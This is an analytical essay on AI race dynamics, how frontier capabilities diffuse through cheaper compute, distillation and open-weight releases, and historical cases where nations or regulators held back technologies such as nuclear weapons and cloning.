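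The curse also works in reverse, because one member can block a treaty that needs every signatory's cooperation if it wrongly thinks the treaty is harmful. A single AI company that sincerely believed a pause would do damage could therefore ruin a pause that all its rivals wanted.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair reason not to defer to the majority in everything. It is less reassuring about irreversible actions, since a hundred useful independent acts might not make up for one permanent disaster. The curse also weakens the hope that responsible leadership would solve the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

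### What a race does to safety

Competition can also affect how carefully developers work. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

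A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues think AI researchers were in roughly this position in 2013, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the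 cost, at:

s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions. If µ is smaller, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to races in which µ = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
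| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Probability that the race ends in disaster*

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when all the teams can see each other's capabilities. The leader then needs to consider only the team in second place. With a lead of Δ, it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e, so it takes more precautions the further ahead it is and hardly any when a rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, but they rarely win.

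There are exceptions. When µ and e are both low, it can be safer for each team to know every team's capability than to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team taking chances is less likely to win against more rivals.

In this model somebody always builds the AI. A team can lose the race but can't prevent it, so the model is no evidence on whether powerful AI is near-inevitable. It does show that the chance of disaster could vary widely even if powerful AI were certain to arrive. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and mergers. They also caution that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

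The results depend heavily on what the racers care about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies and defines each one's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of the other's. If safety work slows capability, a side that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety to the lowest level they can. But this measure of security leaves out the harm from losing control of an AI. A government that cared about that harm would have some reason to slow down even if its rival did not. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams do fear disaster, and they keep some precautions in most races and full precautions in a few.

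### How many developers can reach the frontier

In 2026, the main frontier AI developers are five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI). Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, are also trying to build AGI. A generous count of all such companies would be about a dozen.

Money keeps the number small. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and a year later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that developers were already training models that cost around $1 billion. A company also has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and the data centres themselves. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from 2026, reports that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu AI has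 raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing. (This comparison exaggerates the national gap, because a giant like Alibaba can pay for its models out of its other businesses.)

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is sceptical that DeepSeek broke this pattern when it released its strong R1 model in January 2025. Many people thought it had, and American technology shares plunged. Later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and people still dispute whether DeepSeek reported the model's training cost accurately.

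The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the money. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. In October 2022 the US government began restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Huawei designs Chinese alternatives, but without ASML's best machines its manufacturers have struggled to match TSMC in quality or quantity.

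One developer's decision to hold back makes little difference if the others are very likely to go ahead, even when there are only a few of them. In the earlier calculation, the withdrawal of one company out of five cut the probability from 67% to 59%, but that assumed each company had only a 20% chance of going ahead. The real companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. If each of five has a 90% chance of going ahead, the probability that at least one does so is 99.999%, and it is still 99.99% after one withdraws. Having few developers helps mainly because five companies can reach an agreement more easily than fifty, and because a few governments control the supplies that all of them need.

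The number also depends on the capability and the date. Perhaps a dozen companies can train a model near the frontier this year, but many more will be able to match that model in a few years, as training gets cheaper and developers copy open-weight models.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

American executives and officials often say that China would win the AI race if American companies slowed down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

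The evidence that China is racing towards the same goal is much weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has called the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". One of his co-authors, drawing on their joint research in an article for Transformer, writes that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across industry to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will explore ways of developing it. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need to do.

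Some stories about Chinese projects came from people who stood to gain from them. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. According to an analysis quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race to AGI exists, but mostly between companies based in the United States. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the contest with China is not a race and would not be worth running even if it were.

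But the rivals' investments are real, whatever the motives of the people who talk about them. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing for AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. Beijing has told its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests it sees their knowledge as a matter of national security. China's government may also have plans it has not published.

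Still, most of this shows that China wants a strong AI industry, which few of the critics would deny. Spending a trillion yuan on factory robots and hospital software would not bring superintelligence much closer. On present evidence, the United States and China are competing over AI in general, and several American companies are racing towards AGI. A few less wealthy Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI, but there is no sign so far of a crash programme by their government. That could change, not least because American talk of a race may persuade Chinese leaders to join one.

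Misjudging a rival can do great harm. Bostrom and colleagues describe the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that the leaders of a government AGI project could make the same mistake and take catastrophic risks to beat a rival who was not close. It says Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI before, and recommends spending heavily on intelligence to find out how far China has got.

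A close Chinese competitor would make little difference to one American company deciding whether to hold back, because the company already has four powerful rivals at home. It would matter much more to the American government. If the race is mainly between American companies, the government could slow all of them through its own laws without giving anyone else the lead. If China is close behind, the government could still slow American companies, but it could not delay AGI itself by much without China's agreement or a way to keep China from getting the necessary chips.

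## How a capability spreads once it exists

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to more actors as it becomes cheaper or as they copy it. It is probably the strongest candidate for a near-inevitable development in AI, because followers know the capability is achievable and have several ways to get it. They can wait for cheaper chips, use more efficient algorithms, read what the leader publishes, train on its model's outputs, download a released model, or steal an unreleased one. Keeping a capability from spreading means dealing with all of these routes.

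### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

In 2017, training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) traces such falls to improvements in chips and algorithms. The computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, a gain of 1.4× a year. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months, a gain of 2.5× a year. Together, these gains multiply to 3.6× a year, which would reduce $1,000 to about $6 in four years.

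If the cost of training a model with a given capability falls by a factor of f every year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

years = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(f)

GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while a small company or a university group with a good grant might be able to spend $1 million. The table applies the formula to four estimates of algorithmic progress, assuming that chip prices stay the same.

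| Fall in cost per year | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.7 |

If only chips improved, the cost of reproducing a capability would take about 13 years to fall from $100 million to $1 million. With algorithmic progress alone, the same fall would take 4.2 years at the lowest estimated rate and 1.1 years at the highest, which is twenty times the lowest. Adding better chips shortens those times to 3.2 and 1.0 years, so the timing depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve.

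The formula covers only the compute for one successful training run. Pilz and colleagues say large runs also need talented researchers, whom a newcomer with $1 million may not be able to hire.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The 3× figure comes from an earlier study of the years 2012 to 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.) That study covered only pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It left out post-training, in which developers later teach the model to follow instructions or reason step by step.

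The 6× figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

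Here k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models in the same generation shared methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

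Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated yearly gain. With the Llama 2 models alone, k is 0.20 and the gain is 4×. With the Llama 3.1 models alone, k is 0.12 and the gain is 20×, and Ho and colleagues don't know why that generation is different. Each of these estimates uses only four models. Ho and colleagues' full range for the yearly gain is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

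MIRI used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it found the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those records. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16× a year across the levels, and by about 60× a year in an average that weighted the levels by the author's judgement.

This method is very sensitive to unusual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues warn that counting this as one month of algorithmic progress would imply a yearly rate of 5¹², or more than 200 million. A better explanation is that xAI used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. When Ho and colleagues tried a direct method much like MIRI's as a check, their estimates ranged from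 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and they called the method quite unreliable. MIRI's median is more stable than its average. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the average to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×.

Some of MIRI's gains may also be less useful than they look. In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that developers tune later models more closely to the benchmarks. The critic also argued that models trained to reason at length use more compute every time they answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× was too low. The author's overall best guess is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

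The studies also had different aims. Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much methods had improved at the frontier, so they excluded models that had learned from other models. MIRI included those models because it wanted to measure how quickly others catch up. MIRI's aim is the right one for diffusion, because a follower will use whatever help it can get. Excluding those models explains little of the gap in the results, though, since Ho and colleagues still got about 5× when they put them back in. A reasonable planning range is 6× to 20× a year, which would cut the cost of a $100 million capability to $1 million in about one and a half to two and a half years.

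The word "algorithmic" may be misleading, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. A company can probably keep a dataset secret for longer than an idea, which any departing employee can take to a rival. But a model's answers to customers reveal some of what is in its training data.

### Copying the leader

Leading companies now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that new methods spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs, and rivals who discover the same methods independently. Small groups may struggle to make these discoveries themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's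 review, which found that the largest past advances required large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

Secrecy has not held back well-funded rivals for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model, but the release helped rivals by showing that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. DeepSeek also published its method.

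A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs access to the stronger model but doesn't need to know how it works. The leader can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious customers or blocking rivals. The leader could stop distillation almost completely by keeping the model for internal use, but would lose the revenue from selling access.

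Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found that a leading Chinese model was far behind the best American ones at attacking software. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason. It could explain the gap if the American models refuse most requests for working attacks, because a developer training on their outputs would then collect few examples.

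Theft is the only way a capability can spread without both the leader's cooperation and a loss of quality. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so theft might add only one actor, while a public release adds millions. But a leak can also make a model widely available, as happened in 2023, when Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers and others were sharing the weights online within about a week.

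### How far behind open-weight models are

People who download an open-weight model don't have to pay for its training, so how quickly a capability spreads depends largely on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks as Ho and colleagues' scale does. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. This test is generous, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher. The average gap was 8 points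 on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Both figures are probably too low. Edwards and Emberson note that companies don't always release their best closed models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside firms to host the Chinese models, and these firms may run them badly.

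For some purposes, results for a single dangerous skill are more useful than an average over many tests. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that normally require over ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

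AISI warns against projecting this forward. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were older than both. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese model in the later joint test, did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. We can't yet tell whether the lag on the newest hacking skills will be seven months or two years.

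The lag has varied over a longer period without a clear trend. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months and reports that it has narrowed over two years. But Epoch's four-month figure is slightly longer than the three-month average it found for January 2023 to October 2025.

Many of these models are too large for a home computer, but Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate of how far smaller ones lag behind the frontier. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 17.5 gigabytes and fits on an expensive gaming graphics card. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on Epoch's index, between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, from February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, from April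 2025). This suggests that a well-equipped hobbyist was ten to twelve months behind the frontier. However, the estimate relies on one model, whose score has a margin of error of several points, and compressing a model to four bits usually makes it somewhat less capable.

### Why the leader stays ahead

Leading developers can keep their advantage even if everyone can afford last year's best model. Pilz and colleagues explain this by two effects of more efficient training. A given capability costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more capability, which they call the performance effect.

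Suppose efficiency improves tenfold. A capability that used to cost $100 million now costs $10 million, so a company with $10 million can afford it. A leader that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion.

We can use Ho and colleagues' equation to work out the gap. If both companies have the same methods, b is the same for both and cancels out:

C(leader) − C(follower) = k ln(F(leader) / F(follower))

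With k at 0.168, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 0.77 units behind, however good the methods become. If it keeps its compute constant, better methods will bring it to the leader's present level in 0.77/0.297 = 2.6 years, the same as in the 6× row of the table. The frontier has been rising faster, by 0.55 units a year, because leaders also buy more compute. At that rate it would rise by 1.4 units over the same 2.6 years, almost twice as much as the follower.

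A developer's lead can shrink if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them very little since then, so other developers have caught up. A small lead can also matter more than its size suggests. In financial trading or a lawsuit, someone who is slightly better than their opponent may win nearly everything.

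The claim that capabilities diffuse is therefore about absolute levels of ability and implies little about relative power. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the danger spreads as that level becomes cheaper to reach, even if the leaders are far ahead by then. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a lead would always help defenders, since a very good protein-design model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. They add that some risky tools never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

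### The cost of running a model

A person who has downloaded a model still has to run it. The price of doing so has fallen quickly, but estimates of how quickly vary as widely as those for training. OpenAI has claimed a fall of 40× a year for a given level of intelligence. MIRI cites this figure along with an Epoch analysis that found 9×, 40× or 900× a year, depending on the level of capability. These rates usually measure the price per token (a word or part of a word), and newer models often generate many more tokens before they answer. MIRI cites a study by Gundlach and others that allowed for this and found a fall of only 5× to 10× a year.

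Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. But it cost more to run, because it used far more tokens at a similar price per token.

Running costs are currently not much of a barrier to hacking with AI. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

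Costs matter more for large-scale use. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, about the combined memory of twenty high-end gaming cards, so most users will rent hardware in a data centre, whose owner can refuse them. A group that can run one copy may be able to attack a few targets, but it would need thousands of copies, and the chips to run them, to attack thousands of targets at once or replace the staff of a large company. Export controls on chips can limit large-scale use even after the weights are public.

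### Delay and prevention

A barrier that makes training more expensive usually buys a fixed amount of time. If it multiplies a follower's costs by m, it postpones the day when the follower can afford the capability by:

delay = ln(m) / ln(f)

Suppose export controls triple the price of compute for some group of companies. If efficiency improves by 3× a year, the controls delay those companies by one year. At 6× a year the delay is about seven months, and at 60× it is about three months. To keep the capability out of reach permanently, the controls would have to raise the price of compute every year as fast as efficiency improved.

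Secrecy lowers f for everyone outside the leading companies. If their rate of improvement drops from 16× to 4× a year, the time it takes a capability's cost to fall from $100 million to $1 million doubles from 1.7 to 3.3 years. That time would become infinite only if both chips and methods stopped improving for outsiders, which could happen without any policy if efficiency gains ran out. For example, if chips and methods together could make a capability at most ten times cheaper, one that cost $1 billion at first would never cost less than $100 million, and small groups would have to get it from weights someone else released.

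Most of the best open-weight models in Epoch's data for early 2026 come from a handful of Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Any of these companies could decide to stop releasing weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but offered Muse Spark, its new model of April 2026, only as a service. If one Chinese company did the same, the others would probably fill the gap within months. But the Chinese government has authority over all of them and could end most of these releases with one order. The spread of frontier capabilities through open weights is therefore something the Chinese government could steer, but it is close to inevitable for any single company or for the American government acting alone.

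The short lags of recent years are weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem, because they come from a period when companies could freely release weights and sold access to most of their best models. Nobody has tested how long the lag would be if major governments restricted releases and leading developers kept their strongest models private. Followers would then have to pay for their own training runs (see the cost table) and would have less to copy. A lag of two to four years seems plausible for a general capability, and perhaps longer for one that takes huge amounts of compute to run.

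That would still only delay the spread. To prevent it, somebody would have to stop the first developer from creating the capability, or keep control of the chips and the weights for as long as anyone wanted them. But a delay can be valuable. AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar, and they could fix many more in two years than in four months. Holding back weights also lets a company decide later whether to make a release it can't undo.

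## When technologies have been delayed or given up

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists candidate examples, drawn from the public record, of valuable technologies that people could have built but chose not to. Some arrived decades or centuries late, and others never arrived. We would expect to find hardly any such technologies if competition always defeated restraint.

He suggests six causes for the late arrivals. Sometimes nobody saw an easy improvement, as with the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after people had woven cloth for about five thousand years. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. The other causes are local taste, government policy, bureaucratic infighting and earlier choices that drew money elsewhere. Infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme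 and the first Soviet long-range missiles, and earlier funding choices may have delayed neural networks.

Most of the abandoned projects on his list were military. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several schemes for missile defence in space. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. American, British and Soviet planners abandoned "death dust", radioactive material to scatter over an enemy.

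Like Merton's multiples, these cases are examples, not a representative sample. Maas doesn't count the dangerous technologies that people went on to build, so we can't use his list to estimate how often restraint succeeds. He thinks it understates the number of refusals, because people remember arms races and failed treaties, while weapons that nobody built are recorded briefly or not at all. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked.

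Sometimes they are right, though. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed very heavy shielding to protect their crews. In Project West Ford, another of Maas's cases, the United States put copper needles into orbit as a giant radio reflector, but communications satellites soon did the job better. A case is good evidence of restraint only if the technology would have worked and someone who wanted it and had the means to build it deliberately chose not to.

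A delay caused by neglect can easily look like deliberate restraint. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She infers that economic forces are weaker than people think, which seems fair. But nobody refused penicillin, so the case is little evidence of whether people can turn down something they know to be valuable.

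### Nuclear weapons since 1963

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. By the end of the 1970s, China and India had tested nuclear devices and Israel had almost certainly built some. That brought the total to seven, or eight counting South Africa, which was starting to build weapons then and dismantled all six of them around 1990. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons.

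Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests and describing what might happen if such efforts failed, so he had a reason to make the prospect frightening. We can't credit policy with the whole gap between the 25 nuclear-armed countries he warned of and today's nine, because some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb anyway.

Maas has better evidence than the forecast. He counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. If his total includes the ten states that have built a bomb, then 21 to 28 programmes, or about 70%, ended without one. No other part of his survey gives a total from which to calculate the share abandoned. This total is rough, because it counts a government that merely discussed the bomb the same as one that built reactors for it.

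Sweden passes all three tests fairly well. It had uranium, reactors and physicists who worked on weapon designs in the 1950s and 1960s, and many of its officers wanted the bomb. The government let the programme lapse and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Cost, public opposition and the expectation that the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked all played a part. Other cases were less voluntary. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

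The record therefore shows that powerful states can keep a feasible and wanted weapon from spreading widely for sixty years, but not that anyone can stop the first country from building it. The cost of building a bomb also hasn't fallen in the way that makes AI capabilities spread, because making enriched uranium or plutonium still takes a large industrial plant.

### Cloning and a vaccine

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, after 277 attempts to produce a cloned embryo had led to one live lamb. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported that placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers had produced two cloned monkeys. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. The monkey results suggest that a determined laboratory could do it, but that many pregnancies would fail.

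Dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is not binding. Grace finds it notable that countries refrain from cloning and genetically altering people without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks both would make a country more competitive. When a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

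The refusal to clone humans was plainly deliberate, but demand was weak. Most couples who can't conceive have other treatments. A government that cloned a brilliant mathematician would have to wait some twenty years for the clones to grow up, and they might not choose to become mathematicians.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has also studied valuable technologies that people resisted, including vaccines against group A streptococcus. This bacterium causes sore throats and can lead to fatal heart disease. Grace writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban followed a small trial in the 1960s in which a few vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the disease the vaccine was meant to prevent.

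One cautious regulator thus held back research for about three decades without any treaty, and restraint of this kind can kill people. The ban can't explain the whole delay, however, because there is still no licensed vaccine about twenty years after the FDA lifted it. Companies also stood to earn less from a vaccine than the death toll suggests, since most of the deaths occur in poor countries and Americans can usually take penicillin before the infection damages the heart.

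### Two cases that don't hold up

Maas's examples include a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. Historians of Japan now doubt that there was a ban. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths and restricted who could own a gun, but lords kept guns in their armouries and villagers used them against animals that ate their crops. Japan was also at peace for about two centuries after a rebellion ended in 1638, so armies had little reason to buy more guns.

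Electric cars are an even weaker case. They made up more than a third of American car production in 1900, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. Taste may have contributed, but by 1912 a petrol car cost around $650 and an electric roadster around $1,750, and drivers had few places to charge outside the cities. Electric cars are an example of path dependence, since they lost in the market and nobody decided to hold them back.

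### The objection from substitutes

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have limited some technologies, but think these were easy to limit. A country can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also make electricity. Cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a real advantage. They expect that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it quickly provides something that nothing else can.

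Barnett and colleagues give encryption as one example. In the 1990s, the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials read private messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated by taking the designs abroad.

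They are right about nuclear power and probably about cloning. The vaccine also fits their argument, since Americans had penicillin. Nuclear weapons fit it less well. They use the bomb as proof that restraint fails when a weapon is vastly better than its alternatives, and they say that "many countries" built it. But only nine of more than 190 countries did, a minority even of the governments that looked into it.

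They could reply that American protection gave Sweden and other countries a substitute for their own bomb. That is plausible, but it changes the argument, because the substitute was then a political arrangement rather than a technology. If so, governments may be able to arrange substitutes for other technologies, for instance by guaranteeing a country's security and a share of AI's benefits if it gives up its own AGI project.

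Encryption may also have been hard to control because anyone could copy the software for almost nothing, and no inspector could hope to find the copies. A nuclear weapon offers a greater advantage than an encryption program, yet governments have controlled nuclear weapons far better because they are so much harder to make. The ease of copying seems to matter at least as much as the size or speed of the advantage. The weights of a finished AI model are as easy to copy as encryption software, but training a new frontier model takes an industrial plant, as making a nuclear weapon does.

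Maas's point about missing records also applies here, since Barnett and colleagues chose their examples from the failures that people remember. This is a reason to be less confident in their rule, but we can't correct for the missing cases because we don't know how many there were or why people gave up those technologies.

Other critics have replied that humanity's ability to coordinate can change, so a better-organised civilisation might restrain powerful technologies even if competing states have usually failed to. The history of nuclear inspection offers some support for this. In 1945, no international body inspected nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and in 1991, after the Gulf War, its inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium while they visited only the sites it had declared. Governments then agreed to give inspectors broader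 powers. But this took half a century, and coordination can also get worse. Past failures don't prove that restraint is impossible, but AI developers and governments may still not learn to cooperate in time.

### What favoured restraint

The cases suggest that restraint is more likely when it requires little sacrifice, when half-finished work brings no profit, when outsiders can detect cheating, when strong governments enforce it, and when the public finds the technology repugnant. The table gives a rough judgement of each condition.

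| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Human cloning | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs little | For countries with a powerful protector | Yes | Only for those who expect the system to harm them |
| Half-finished work brings no profit | Partly, though reactors also make electricity | Mostly | No, because developers sell each model along the way |
| Outsiders can detect cheating | Usually | Poorly | Well for huge training runs, poorly for research |
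| Strong governments enforce refusal | Yes | Within their own borders | Not so far, apart from export controls on chips |
| The public finds it repugnant | Partly | Yes | Less so |

Maas reaches a similar view. He says past projects were easier to stop when they needed long development for an uncertain benefit, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked them. He says these conditions apply to AI only weakly or not at all. He also thinks AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

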